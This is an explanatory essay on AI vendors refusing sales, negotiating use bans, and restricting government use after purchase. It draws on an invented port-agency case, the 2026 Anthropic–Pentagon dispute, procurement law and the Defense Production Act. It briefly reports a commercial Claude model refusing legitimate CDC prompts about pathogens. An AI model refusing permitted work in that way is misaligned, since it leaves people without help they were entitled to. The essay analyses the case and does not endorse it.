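# Refusing to sell, agreeing terms, and restricting use after a government has bought an AI system

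## The three acts and the charge of a "corporate veto"

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies, which often limit what a buyer may do with it. A company that makes an AI system and sells or licenses it (a vendor) can restrict a government in three ways. It can refuse to sell. It can sell on terms that forbid certain uses, if the government accepts them. Once the system is in service, it can also act against a use, either by enforcing a term the government accepted or by imposing a new one. Critics often call all three acts a "veto", arguing that private firms are blocking acts that an elected government has authorised. In 2026 that charge was at the centre of a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

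In an invented case, a Port Inspection Agency wants a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to go through cargo documents and flag shipments worth opening. The agency adds in its call for bids that it may later use the model to compile files on individual dock workers from phone-location data, which it can lawfully buy. Tolliver, a vendor with a suitable model, dislikes that idea and does not bid, and the agency hires a competitor. This is a refusal to sell, a term that also covers declining to renew an expiring contract.

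Suppose instead that Tolliver does bid, with a clause that bars the agency from using the model to compile files on individuals. The agency's contracting officer could ask Tolliver to drop the clause, bargain over its wording or pick another bidder, but she signs. The clause is a use restriction, a limit on what the buyer may do with the system. It is also a negotiated term, because an authorised official accepted it before the purchase.

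A year later, the inspectors run every manifest through the model before a crane moves, and the clerks who used to read the manifests have gone to other jobs. If a team at the agency starts compiling files on dock workers and Tolliver cuts off that team's access under the clause, that is enforcement. But the agency might have kept to the contract, and Tolliver might still decide that its model should no longer help choose which ships armed officers board, a use that the contract allowed and that the agency has relied on for months. Blocking that use is a unilateral change, meaning a new or altered restriction that one party imposes during the contract without the other's agreement. An inspector looking at an error message may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because the difference is in what the agency signed.

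### Contracts, servers and models

Vendors usually set out their use restrictions in a standing usage policy, which binds a government buyer only if it is part of the contract. Vendors also write different policies for different customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for instance. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select a target and fire on it by itself.

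Often the vendor and the government have no direct contract for the system. A prime contractor holds the government contract and brings in the AI vendor as a supplier. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, ran through partners such as the data-analysis company Palantir, and it was the partners who agreed to the usage policy. This arrangement makes it harder to tell whether the government consented to the vendor's restrictions. If Tolliver's ban on personal files appears only in its agreement with a prime contractor, the inspection agency may never have read it, let alone accepted it.

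Tolliver could block its customer because its model was hosted on servers that Tolliver controlled, which let it update the model or cut off access. A delivered model runs on systems the vendor cannot reach. If Tolliver had delivered its model to run on the agency's own machines, it could have complained, sued or withheld the next version, but it could not have stopped anything that morning. Anthropic's defence models were delivered. The company gave evidence that, after deployment, it could not see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic also could not patch Claude like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before approving it. A vendor that delivers a model therefore loses the ability to shut it off, but keeps some influence because it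 shaped the model beforehand and will train the next one.

A limit can also be either written into a contract or built into a model. A contractual limit is a promise by the buyer, and if the buyer breaks it, nothing happens until somebody notices and acts. The California court described the usage policy for defence work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. To build a limit into a model, the vendor trains it to refuse certain requests, whoever is asking and whatever the contract permits. The limit remains in the model after delivery. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gives the example of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make. Live safeguards, software that monitors a model's traffic and can intervene,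 fall between the two. Commercial Claude has them, but the defence version had only a monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read and which did not affect the model's behaviour.

Built-in limits can block work that nobody meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, cites this episode to argue that technical controls lack the context a human institution would have, since a disease agency has good reason to ask about pathogens. It considers the Pentagon's worry about such refusals legitimate, but calls the government's later measures against Anthropic excessively punitive. There is little evidence of anything worse than clumsiness. Anthropic worked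 with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

Refusals like these are hard to classify under the three acts because no one at the vendor makes a decision at the moment of refusal. A limit the agency knew about when it bought the model resembles a negotiated term, while one that appears unannounced in a replacement model looks much more like a unilateral change.

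### The charge

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon for about two years on terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 it refused to replace those bans with a term allowing every lawful use. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. The California court struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld another in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

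The word "veto" came from Hegseth. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it; the wording comes from the account of Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. On 27 February he wrote on the platform X that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A little over an hour earlier Trump had posted that Anthropic was trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces both posts in full, and most of what surrounds these phrases is abuse. But Hegseth also set the President and the American people against "unelected tech executives", and that contrast contains an argument, which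 one can lay out in steps:

1. Whether the state carries out a lawful act, such as boarding a ship or striking a military target, is a public decision.
2. Public decisions belong to people whom the public can hold to account. Voters can replace a president, and the legislators they elect can change the law or withhold the money.
3. Voters have no comparable hold over the executives of a company, who answer to its owners.
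4. A vendor that forbids a lawful use puts its executives' judgement in place of the officials' judgement about whether the state should act.
5. Companies should therefore not decide which lawful acts the state may perform.

The military makes the point more matter-of-factly. Semafor reported its position that it should decide how to use a model in war, as it does with any other technology or weapon it buys. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that sided with the government in the D.C. Circuit, has developed the point furthest. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objects to a company that sells into the defence system, presents itself as indispensable and then claims a say over when the country may use what it bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a vendor able to withhold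 or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Thayer also concedes that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". By this argument, Tolliver did nothing wrong when it declined to bid. The objection applies only after a sale, and it gets stronger as the agency comes to depend on the product. This charge is narrower than the one in the posts and harder to answer.

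People who don't side with the Pentagon can still share some of the worry. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a comment sharply critical of the administration, observes that the most consequential rules about military and surveillance AI are emerging from contract negotiations, while legislatures and international forums produce few binding rules. Someone who thinks Anthropic's two bans are wise may still find it odd that they depended on one company's terms.

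The meaning of "lawful" matters because officials make the initial judgement about what the law allows, and the law may be older than the technology. The Internet Governance Project points out that US agencies may legally acquire huge amounts of data about Americans and analyse it with AI, even when the result amounts to mass surveillance. The port agency's location data is a small example of this. A defender of the democratic argument can reply that if the law has fallen behind, the legislature should change it, rather than leave vendors to restrict uses they disapprove of.

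### The reply

Opponents of the charge can accept all its claims about voters and executives, but they think a vendor's ban replaces the state's judgement with the vendor's only in some cases.

In a court brief that the Society for the Rule of Law has publicised, the signatories argue that a private firm may decide how to design what it lawfully sells, and that the department is equally free to reject the product. Chatham House notes that usage restrictions are extremely common, whether by country, by industry or to keep children away from a product. It adds that a buyer who dislikes them can look for another contract.

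The reply then depends on what the government agreed to. The port agency's contracting officer, an accountable official, exercised public authority by signing the ban on personal files. If Tolliver later enforces that ban, it is holding the agency to a decision the agency made. The same defense doesn't apply when Tolliver blocks the choice of ships for boarding, because no official accepted that limit.

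What the government can still do also matters. If Tolliver turns an agency away before any purchase, the agency can still do everything it could do before. After a year of relying on Tolliver's system, the same agency may have no working substitute for weeks. The evidence from the Pentagon is mixed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told PBS that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful applications, which left Anthropic with limited bargaining power. Yet Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude was then the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work. Other vendors were therefore available, but perhaps not for every task or by the Friday deadline.

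Finally, the cases differ in who changed the arrangement. Tolliver changed it by blocking a use that the contract allowed. In the Anthropic dispute, the two bans had been in the defence usage policy throughout, and the department asked for new terms without them in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to help the department move to another provider if it preferred to leave, in a statement that Common Dreams quoted. A company seeking lasting control over its customer's operations would have little reason to make that offer, though the offer does not shorten the time a replacement takes.

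So the reply does not justify every vendor's conduct. A vendor that imposes a new restriction mid-contract, on a system the agency cannot quickly replace, fails all of these comparisons. But by the same reasoning, that vendor's conduct is no grounds for condemning a company that declined to bid.

### What "legitimacy" means

Both arguments are about legitimacy, which here means a justified claim to act as one does. This is different from legality. A clause deep in an annex of Tolliver's contract might let the company revise its usage policy whenever it likes, and a judge might uphold the block on that basis. One could still doubt that Tolliver was justified in imposing a new rule without warning on an agency that had dismissed its clerks. Conversely, a vendor that broke its contract to stop its model from helping in a massacre would be acting unlawfully, but few people would call it unjustified.

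Legitimacy also doesn't depend on whether the company is right about the restricted use. Tolliver may be right that its model picks the wrong ships and gets people hurt, but that doesn't give it the authority to impose its view halfway through a contract. It would still be entitled to insist on a ban that the agency signed, even if it was wrong about the files on dock workers and they turned out to catch smugglers and harm nobody. The Pentagon, by its own account, was fighting for the authority to decide on uses it did not want. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

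## Declining to sell to the government

When Tolliver declines to bid, the Port Inspection Agency keeps its budget and legal powers and can still choose any other bidder. It loses only Tolliver's help, though that may matter because the competitor it hires may have a slower or less accurate model.

### Freedom to choose on both sides

By default, American law lets sellers choose their customers. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), federal prosecutors had charged a soap maker under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, because it refused to supply dealers who undercut its resale prices. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that a private manufacturer with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly may choose whom to deal with and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. A vendor that publishes a list of military projects it won't support is doing something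 similar.

Later decisions narrowed the rule, mostly for monopolists and for firms that agree with one another to refuse to sell. *Colgate* interpreted only antitrust law. It gives companies no constitutional right to refuse to sell to the government, so Congress can pass a law requiring them to sell.

The government is likewise free to choose whom it buys from. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), steel companies sued to stop Labor Secretary Frances Perkins from setting minimum wages for firms that wanted federal contracts. The Supreme Court held that the companies had no legal right at stake, because the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since added rules on competitive bidding, and the Constitution limits the government's power to punish contractors for what they say. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern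 District of California recognized both the freedom and its limits when it called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but struck down the much broader measures against Anthropic. The Pentagon could therefore lawfully have responded to Anthropic's refusal by buying from another company.

### The Defense Production Act

The main US exception to a seller's freedom to refuse is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. Agencies use it routinely, including for software, and under it an AI vendor would have to serve the military first, with the same model everyone else gets. The second lets the president allocate materials and services "upon such conditions"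 as he thinks necessary, and make companies accept contracts. The government used this broader power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it remains largely untested.

The instrument is usually a priority-rated order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this is a purchase order that includes a rating, a symbol for the defence programme, a required delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorised signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defence. The rating is either DO or DX, and DX orders take precedence. A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it and fill it on time, even if other customers have to wait, and may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has fifteen working days to answer a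 DO order and ten to answer a DX order, though in an emergency the deadline can be a matter of hours.

A contractor with a rated order must also pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs to fill that order. An AI vendor that has never dealt with the government could therefore receive a rated order from a prime contractor.

Section 700.13 of the same regulations lists the grounds on which a company may reject an order. It may do so if the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, which might cover a model that an AI lab runs internally and has never released. A supplier that discriminates among its customers cannot use any of these grounds, and the Department of Commerce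 can direct a company to accept an order even when one applies.

The list does not include disapproval of what the buyer plans to do, so a vendor with a moral objection has to express it as something else, most obviously as a term of sale. If every contract Tolliver has ever signed bans files on individuals, it can plausibly call the ban a regular term, but its case is weaker if it waived the ban for two other customers last spring. Anthropic would be somewhere in between. Its defence policy had always included the two disputed bans, but a government lawyer could point to its looser and stricter policies for different customers and deny that any of those policies was regular.

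The Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December 2026. The bill became law at the beginning of September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A lapse would stop agencies from issuing new rated contracts. They could arguably still place rated orders under already rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note on an earlier lapse.

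A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and tighten it. The president can currently use the priority power whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Since the president declares national emergencies, the change might restrain him less than it seems to.

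### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

At the meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock that Friday to accept all lawful uses. He warned that the department would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other treats it as indispensable. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the position "incoherent", as Kahn (2026) reported in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises*. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From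 Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that by the Friday the administration had apparently dropped the plan to use the Act in favour of the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether that plan would have worked.

Anthropic was already supplying Claude and was willing to continue with the two bans in place. The dispute had begun over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform, for which officials wanted every restriction removed. The legal question was therefore whether the Act can compel a company to sell on terms it has never offered. Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on which of two things the government asks for.

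The government might ask Anthropic only to remove the contractual bans. It could argue that Claude without the bans is the same product, with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and abilities. It could add that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses must include the power to set terms of use. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it offers Claude to nobody without them, so the government is demanding a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein finds that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

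The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model. Its legal case for this is weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a product the company does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe the Defense Production Act lets them order products a firm does not normally make, but he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. The government could reply that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, but courts have lately been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem if training a model counts as a kind of editorial choice, which no court has settled.

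The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, whereas the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute about court orders.

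A department's demand to remove the contractual bans could easily lead to a demand to retrain Claude, since Claude might still decline some of the work because of its training.

A company that disobeys such an order faces criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked a court for an emergency stay. He also suggests that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make the company give in.

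### Telling a refusal from a threat

Calling a refusal a "veto" suggests that the company coerced the officials. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick tests for coercion by comparing what will happen to someone who rejects a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if rejecting it leaves the person worse off than that baseline, and an offer if it only adds a possibility that was not there before. "Expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives priority to the moral sense and sets the baseline at what the person is entitled to. A robber who demands money threatens his victim because the victim already has a right to both his wallet and his life. A plumber who won't mend a pipe without payment is not making a threat, because the householder has no right to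 a free repair.

Before any sale, Tolliver is in a position like the plumber's. If the agency rejects the ban on personal files and Tolliver refuses to sell, the agency still has everything it had a right to. The same test applies to a government's demands. The Pentagon could tell Anthropic that it will buy from a competitor unless Anthropic drops its bans. That is ordinary bargaining, because Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business. It would be a threat for the Pentagon to say it will stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic unless the bans are dropped, if Anthropic was entitled to keep that other business.

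The test's weakness is that someone must first decide what the government is entitled to. A critic who believes that companies have a duty to help defend their country will set the baseline higher, and will then see a threat in what Tolliver considers an offer. The test cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that the critic has to argue that the vendor was obliged to sell. A valid rated order is one way to create that obligation, because the government is legally entitled to have it accepted.

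Suppose Tolliver is the only company with a model that can read cargo documents well enough. The agency then has no good alternative, which meets one of Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion. The other is that the proposal must be wrongful, and being the only seller does not make a refusal wrongful. A refusal would be wrongful if Tolliver had a duty to serve, as electricity companies often do in return for a protected monopoly. It could also be wrongful if Tolliver had become the only seller by buying its rivals and shutting them down.

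If five vendors each decide separately not to work on a surveillance project, the agency has no complaint against any of them. If they agree to refuse together, they deprive the agency of the independent sellers it is entitled to. US antitrust law can prohibit such agreements even when the buyer is a government. In 1983 a group of lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal. However, the Court distinguished the lawyers' boycott, which sought more money, from one that civil rights campaigners had organised to win equal treatment. AI companies that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance, with nothing to gain commercially, could argue that the ruling does not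 cover them, but relying on that argument would be risky.

The government's claim to a company's help is strongest in an emergency. Suppose police learn that one of four thousand containers arriving tonight holds explosives, and only Tolliver's model can go through the manifests in time. Most people think that someone who can prevent a disaster without much sacrifice has to help. If so, the agency is entitled to that help, and Tolliver would be making a threat if it demanded a permanent ban on using the model on personal files in exchange. But the duty covers only tonight's search, at a fair price, and doesn't entitle the agency to Tolliver's help with the files next month.

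A duty to help also depends on whether the help would work. Anthropic told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If that was correct, an emergency would have made the refusal more reasonable, because an unreliable weapon can make an emergency worse.

### The supplier nobody can replace

All this may seem too lenient toward the vendor. Suppose only one company has a model that can find enemy submarines in sonar recordings, and it won't sell to the navy. For the navy, the result is the same as if a law forbade the search, yet voters elected the president who ordered it and not the company that prevented it. On this view, refusing to sell a capability that the state cannot get elsewhere has the effect of a veto, and the philosophers' distinction between threats and offers doesn't matter.

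A refusal to sell matters in practice because leading AI models are so expensive to train. In April 2024, Amodei projected that training one would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2025 or 2026 (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). At that cost, few companies could supply a replacement, and a government could not quickly commission its own.

One reply is that the objection would also apply to individuals who refuse. If the only physicist able to design a certain warhead declines to do it, her refusal has the same effect on the state as the sonar company's. Few people would say that she had vetoed the country's defence policy, or that officials may force her to do the work. A company has a weaker claim to a conscience than she does, but an order to a company to build something is in practice an order to its engineers, who have consciences too.

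A veto also binds third parties, so if a governor vetoes a bridge, no contractor can build it with public money. When one contractor merely declines the job, any other may take it. The government can still offer more money, fund a rival's research or change what it is asking for, though each of these takes time, and in some cases too much.

Irreplaceable vendors also seem to be rare. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from, and Kahn reported that OpenAI and Google had apparently placed no restrictions on military use. Claude's position on the military's most sensitive systems was the exception. Grogan argues that governments can also protect themselves with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no vendor can withdraw them later. His paper is a single-author preprint, and his claim that such models have caught up with the best commercial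 ones is too sweeping. An open model may well be good enough for routine work like reading manifests, but it would do little for the admiral if only the best model can find the submarines.

The remaining case is an urgent need that only one company can meet. Here the objection is right about the effect of a refusal until a replacement is available. That is a good reason for a legislature to have a power ready to compel supply, with payment and access to the courts. It is a much weaker reason to say that a company did wrong by declining before anyone had lawfully used such a power. A government that needs the sonar model can ask its legislature for authority to order it, which gives the decision to elected representatives, as the company's critics want.

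### Google and Project Maven

Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven is the best-known refusal in military AI, but it had less effect than its supporters or critics might have guessed. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on it. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within days it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

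The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the employees who had hoped to end the programme did not succeed. The department had months of warning before it lost one supplier, and the loss did not change anyone's authority to analyse the footage.

Google's position changed a good deal. In February 2025 it removed the pledges about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In December 2025 the department announced that it would deploy Google's Gemini models, and by February 2026 outside observers described Google as one of the companies willing to accept all lawful uses. A company's management can end a voluntary refusal whenever it chooses, which makes a corporate veto less of a threat to those who fear it but also less reliable as a safeguard.

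### Letting a contract run out

Google chose not to renew its contract, and contract law normally treats non-renewal like any other refusal, since both sides agreed on an end date and neither owes the other a new contract after it. The baseline test is more sensitive to timing. Nozick discusses a drug addict whose regular dealer suddenly refuses to sell at the usual price and will supply him only if he beats someone up. Nozick treats this as a threat because the dealer would normally have sold to the addict, whereas the same proposal from a stranger is an offer. A vendor that an agency has relied on every day for a year is closer to the regular dealer than to the stranger.

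The agency can reasonably expect enough warning to keep the port working, though it is not entitled to Tolliver's model for ever. Suppose the contract ends on 30 June. If Tolliver announces the previous autumn that it will not renew, the agency can invite new bids, test a replacement and train its inspectors. If Tolliver waits until 28 June, the cranes stop on 1 July, much as they would if it had cut the agency off mid-contract. Non-renewal therefore counts as a refusal to sell only when the government has time to replace the system.

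How much notice an agency needs depends on the system. The Pentagon had about nine months' notice on Maven. Lawfare reported that when the administration broke with Anthropic, Hegseth's designation allowed a six-month transition in which the company would keep serving the military. That gives some idea of how long officials thought they needed, although they chose the figure during the dispute. An agency can protect itself by writing a notice period into the contract, and if it receives fair notice and does nothing, it cannot blame the vendor for the result. But if Tolliver waits until the last week to say it will renew only if the agency accepts a new ban, it is using the agency's dependence to win terms, and its freedom to choose its customers does not justify that.

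## How use restrictions become terms the government has accepted

Tolliver's ban on compiling files about individuals starts as a line in the usage policy that Tolliver writes alone. The ban binds the Port Inspection Agency only once someone with authority to commit the agency accepts it, and American law is strict about who has that authority. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local agents had told Idaho farmers that a government insurer would cover their reseeded wheat, although the insurer's regulations excluded such crops. After drought destroyed the wheat, the Supreme Court held that the insurer owed nothing, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority.

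Only the contracting officer, or another official with the same power, can accept Tolliver's ban for the agency. An inspector who clicks "I agree" when she first opens the software has therefore probably bound nobody. How clearly the official accepts the ban, and what Tolliver can do if the agency ignores it, depend on how the agency buys the system.

### Negotiated contracts and commercial licences

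For a system built to order, the officer normally uses a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases. Most of the contract is standard clauses. If Tolliver wants its ban included, the two sides have to add it as a special clause or as part of the description of the work. Both then sign the same text, so there is little doubt about what the agency accepted. If two parts of the contract conflict, a ranking clause determines which one prevails.

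Tolliver's model is an off-the-shelf product, though, and the government buys those differently. Since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four industry groups filed on Anthropic's side. The terms of these purchases are supposed to follow standard commercial practice, except for clauses that carry out a law or executive order.

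For software, section 12.212 of the FAR has long required agencies to accept the licence that the seller customarily offers the public, if it complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. Section 227.7202 of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has a similar rule, under which the government gets only the rights in the licence and an officer who needs more has to negotiate for them. The FAR is changing, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has worked under a temporary rewrite of the FAR's part on commercial purchases since 3 November 2025.

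An officer who buys this way may accept Tolliver's ban simply by attaching the company's standard licence to the order, because she then consents to all its terms, including any she only skimmed. But the standard terms for commercial purchases have traditionally ranked a software licence fourth in order of precedence, below the schedule that lists what the agency is buying and below the clauses that implement federal law. If the schedule includes "profiles of individual workers" and the attached licence forbids them, the schedule takes precedence, so Tolliver needs to read the schedule before signing.

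If the agency breaks a ban it accepted, Tolliver can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the contractor must typically keep performing while the claim is pending, and that the remedy is usually money. Tolliver can therefore hold the agency liable for making the files but cannot stop it.

### Other transactions

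The Pentagon can also buy through an "other transaction", a type of agreement that Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The FAR does not apply to these agreements. In July 2025 the department's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, worth up to $200 million.

The parties to an other transaction have to negotiate almost all of its terms. If Tolliver signed one with the Pentagon, the agreement would have to say whether the usage policy was part of the deal, which document prevailed in a conflict, and how either side could end it. Even the Contract Disputes Act's procedures apply only if the parties choose to include them. A well-advised vendor could win a right to suspend access that it would struggle to get in a FAR contract, but a careless vendor could sign a ban with no procedure for enforcing it. Tillipman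 points out that outsiders cannot judge whether a company's "red lines" are enforceable until they know which kind of agreement contains them.

### Prime contractors and resellers

Many agencies never deal with the vendor. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that in August 2025 GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that other agencies can order from. The companies had also been reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. GSA's officers negotiate the main terms of such a catalogue and other agencies order from it, so the people who accepted a restriction may not work for the agency that has to obey it.

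When a prime contractor supplies the model, it has one contract with the agency and another with Tolliver. A ban in Tolliver's contract binds only the prime contractor unless the prime contractor writes it into the agency's contract too. Government terms can also fail to reach the vendor. BSA, a software trade group, complained to GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop the models. If the agency insists on every lawful use and Tolliver forbids one of them, the prime contractor will have to breach one of its contracts or find another model.

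Courts have sometimes protected a software company that had no direct contract with the government. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), a German company had sold the US Navy a 3D graphics program through a reseller, and the Navy installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contract cases, held that the Navy had an implied licence to do so only if it used a tracking program to limit how many people ran the software at once. The Navy had not used one, so it had infringed the company's copyright. The court inferred this condition, which concerned copying, from the parties' dealings. A court might be less willing to infer from similar dealings that the Navy had promised never to use a program for surveillance.

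A vendor may also try to rely on its own licence. In *Avue Technologies v. HHS* (2024), the software company Avue claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had broken its licence terms, though the agency had ordered the product from a reseller. A contract appeals board dismissed the claim because Avue was not a party to a procurement contract. The Federal Circuit told the board to consider the claim, including whether the licence made Avue a party to such a contract.

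The partners that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and there is good evidence that the department knew about the restrictions and put up with them. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, complained in a memorandum that Anthropic had questioned a military use that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in its contract with the prime contractor. Since he relied on the terms, he presumably knew about them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also records that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after eighteen months of vetting, while the two bans were in place. This is weaker evidence that an authorised official ever promised Anthropic to obey the restrictions.

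### Limits on copying and limits on operations

Governments routinely accept limits on things they have paid for. When a company has developed software with its own money, a long-standing Pentagon clause lets the government run it on only one computer at a time unless the contract allows more. Sellers of satellite images often restrict who else may receive them. Some licences cover use as well as copying. Sun Microsystems, for instance, had users of its Java software acknowledge that it was not designed for running nuclear facilities.

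A limit on copying mostly protects the seller's income, and a navy that needs a thousand more copies can buy them. Tolliver, however, won't sell the agency the right to compile files on dock workers at any price, so the agency has to use another product or give up the plan. The copying limit also leaves the agency free to decide what to do with the copies it has, but Tolliver's ban concerns which lawful acts the state performs, a choice the critics want to reserve for officials.

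A software company can check a limit on copies by counting installations, but to check a ban on using its model to help pick targets, a vendor would have to look into a classified operation. Disputes over such a ban can also be more urgent, because a commander may have to decide about a target in minutes, while an argument about unpaid copies can wait for a judge.

The closest precedent outside AI involves drugs used for executions in American prisons. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred its distributors from reselling seven of its drugs to prisons for that purpose, and required government buyers to certify that they would use the drugs only to treat patients. Executions were lawful in the states concerned, but Pfizer objected to them on principle. The states could look for other suppliers or another method. A seller had therefore set a moral limit on lawful state force before 2026, although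 a prison has years to plan an execution and so has time to find an alternative.

### The government's move to "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the department (Department of War, 2026). He ordered Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Defense One, 2026). Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model trained to refuse a lawful request might be unacceptable even if the contract allowed the request.

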